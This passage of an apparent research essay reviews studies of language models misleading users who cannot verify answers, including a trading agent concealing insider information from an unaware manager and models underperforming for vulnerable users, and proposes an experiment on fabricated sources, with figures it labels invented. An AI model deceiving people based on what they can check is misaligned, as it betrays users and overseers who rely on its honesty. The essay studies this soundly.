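A few experiments vary the user's knowledge more directly. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compares six models' advice on quitting smoking. Five of them gave self-described experts fewer of the key facts than they gave novices. The models adapted to the knowledge users claimed, but leaving out what an expert probably knows isn't the same as misleading the expert.

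*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) comes closer to measuring honesty. It adds short biographies to multiple-choice questions, varying the user's education, command of English and country of origin, and looks for questions that a model answers correctly for some users but not others. It finds that this underperformance disproportionately affects vulnerable users. A model that gives one user a wrong answer and another the right one must have had access to the right answer. But it might be imitating the kind of text in which such a biography would appear, without estimating what that user would notice.

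*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing for blind spots. A trading agent receives a secret tip about a merger, trades on it, and must later report to its manager, Amy, whether it had received non-public information. The two versions of the experiment differed only in what Amy knew. In one she had no information beyond the report, and in the other she had already seen the message containing the tip. No payoff favored concealment in either version. When Amy didn't know about the tip, the preference for concealing it was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen.

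These models were more likely to lie to someone who would not already know the truth. But the prompt stated what Amy knew, so the models didn't have to infer it. The version in which she knew also repeated that the agent had received the tip, which might have made the truth more prominent. A follow-up on how the prompt worded her beliefs was inconclusive, and the effect's size depended heavily on how the researchers framed the choice.

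Economists study a related problem in markets such as car repair, where the customer often can't tell which service was necessary. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) applies the standard model of these markets to AI experts. In one condition, experts must charge the price of the treatment they actually provide. The model predicts that self-interested experts will then set prices that earn the same profit on every treatment, which removes the reason to recommend the wrong one. A similar experiment on language models could keep the advice and the payment fixed and change only what the customer can verify.

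### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have measured a model's estimate of what a rater knows and then tested whether that estimate predicts misleading answers. The design below is a proposal, and its numbers are invented.

The questions would cover obscure points of tax law and rare drug interactions that the model can only partly answer. An honest answer would admit the gap, while a misleading one would invent a source to fill it. Each prompt would identify the rater as a tax adviser or a pharmacist and state that the rating determines the model's score. Each rater is an expert on one subject and a novice on the other, so neither is stricter overall. The same member of the public would ask every question, because a model might reasonably explain things differently to a tax adviser than to a pharmacist.

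Researchers would first measure the acceptance estimate in a separate conversation by showing the model a finished answer with an invented source and asking how likely the named rater is to approve it. In another conversation that doesn't mention a rater, they would ask how likely the source is to be real. After both conversations, the model would answer the questions itself. An answer would count as misleading if it cited a source the model had rated as probably not real.

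| Subject | Rater | Estimated chance of approval | Misleading answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | Tax adviser | 20% | 8% |
| Tax | Pharmacist | 70% | 28% |
| Drugs | Tax adviser | 80% | 30% |
| Drugs | Pharmacist | 20% | 6% |

The effect of expertise is the average difference between novice and expert raters:

expertise gap = ½ × [(28 − 8) + (30 − 6)] = 22 points

If a model were just less careful with tax advisers, it might mislead them 30% of the time and pharmacists 10% of the time, on both subjects. Its gap would be ½ × [(10 − 30) + (30 − 10)] = 0.

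A large gap would show that the model adapts to expertise, but the model might just be less careful with novices in general. To test this, the researchers would include errors that a novice can catch, such as a column of figures that doesn't add up. A pharmacist would probably accept an invented tax ruling but notice a wrong total. If the acceptance estimate explains the model's behavior, the model should invent rulings for the pharmacist but not falsify totals. Across the questions, the rate of misleading answers should rise most where the estimated chance of approval rises most.

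Real tax advisers and pharmacists would rate the same answers so the researchers could calculate Brier scores for the model's estimates. A model could act on a wrong estimate. That estimate would explain the model's behavior but would not be knowledge of a blind spot.

Current models might invent too few sources for the experiment to detect a difference. With 300 answers in each condition, the standard error of the difference between rates of 10% and 20% is about 2.9 points, but detecting a difference between rates near 1% would require far more answers. The researchers could first test the method on a model trained like the one in Williams and colleagues' study, with raters who reward invented sources only in subjects they don't know.

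They could then add that the pharmacist has a searchable database of tax rulings, which changes the rater's means of checking but not the rater's expertise. Both the estimated chance of approval and the rate of invented rulings should fall. If the estimate fell but the model invented just as many rulings, the stated estimate would not be guiding its answers. If the model invented fewer rulings but its estimate stayed the same, it would be responding to the database in a way that the question about approval did not measure.
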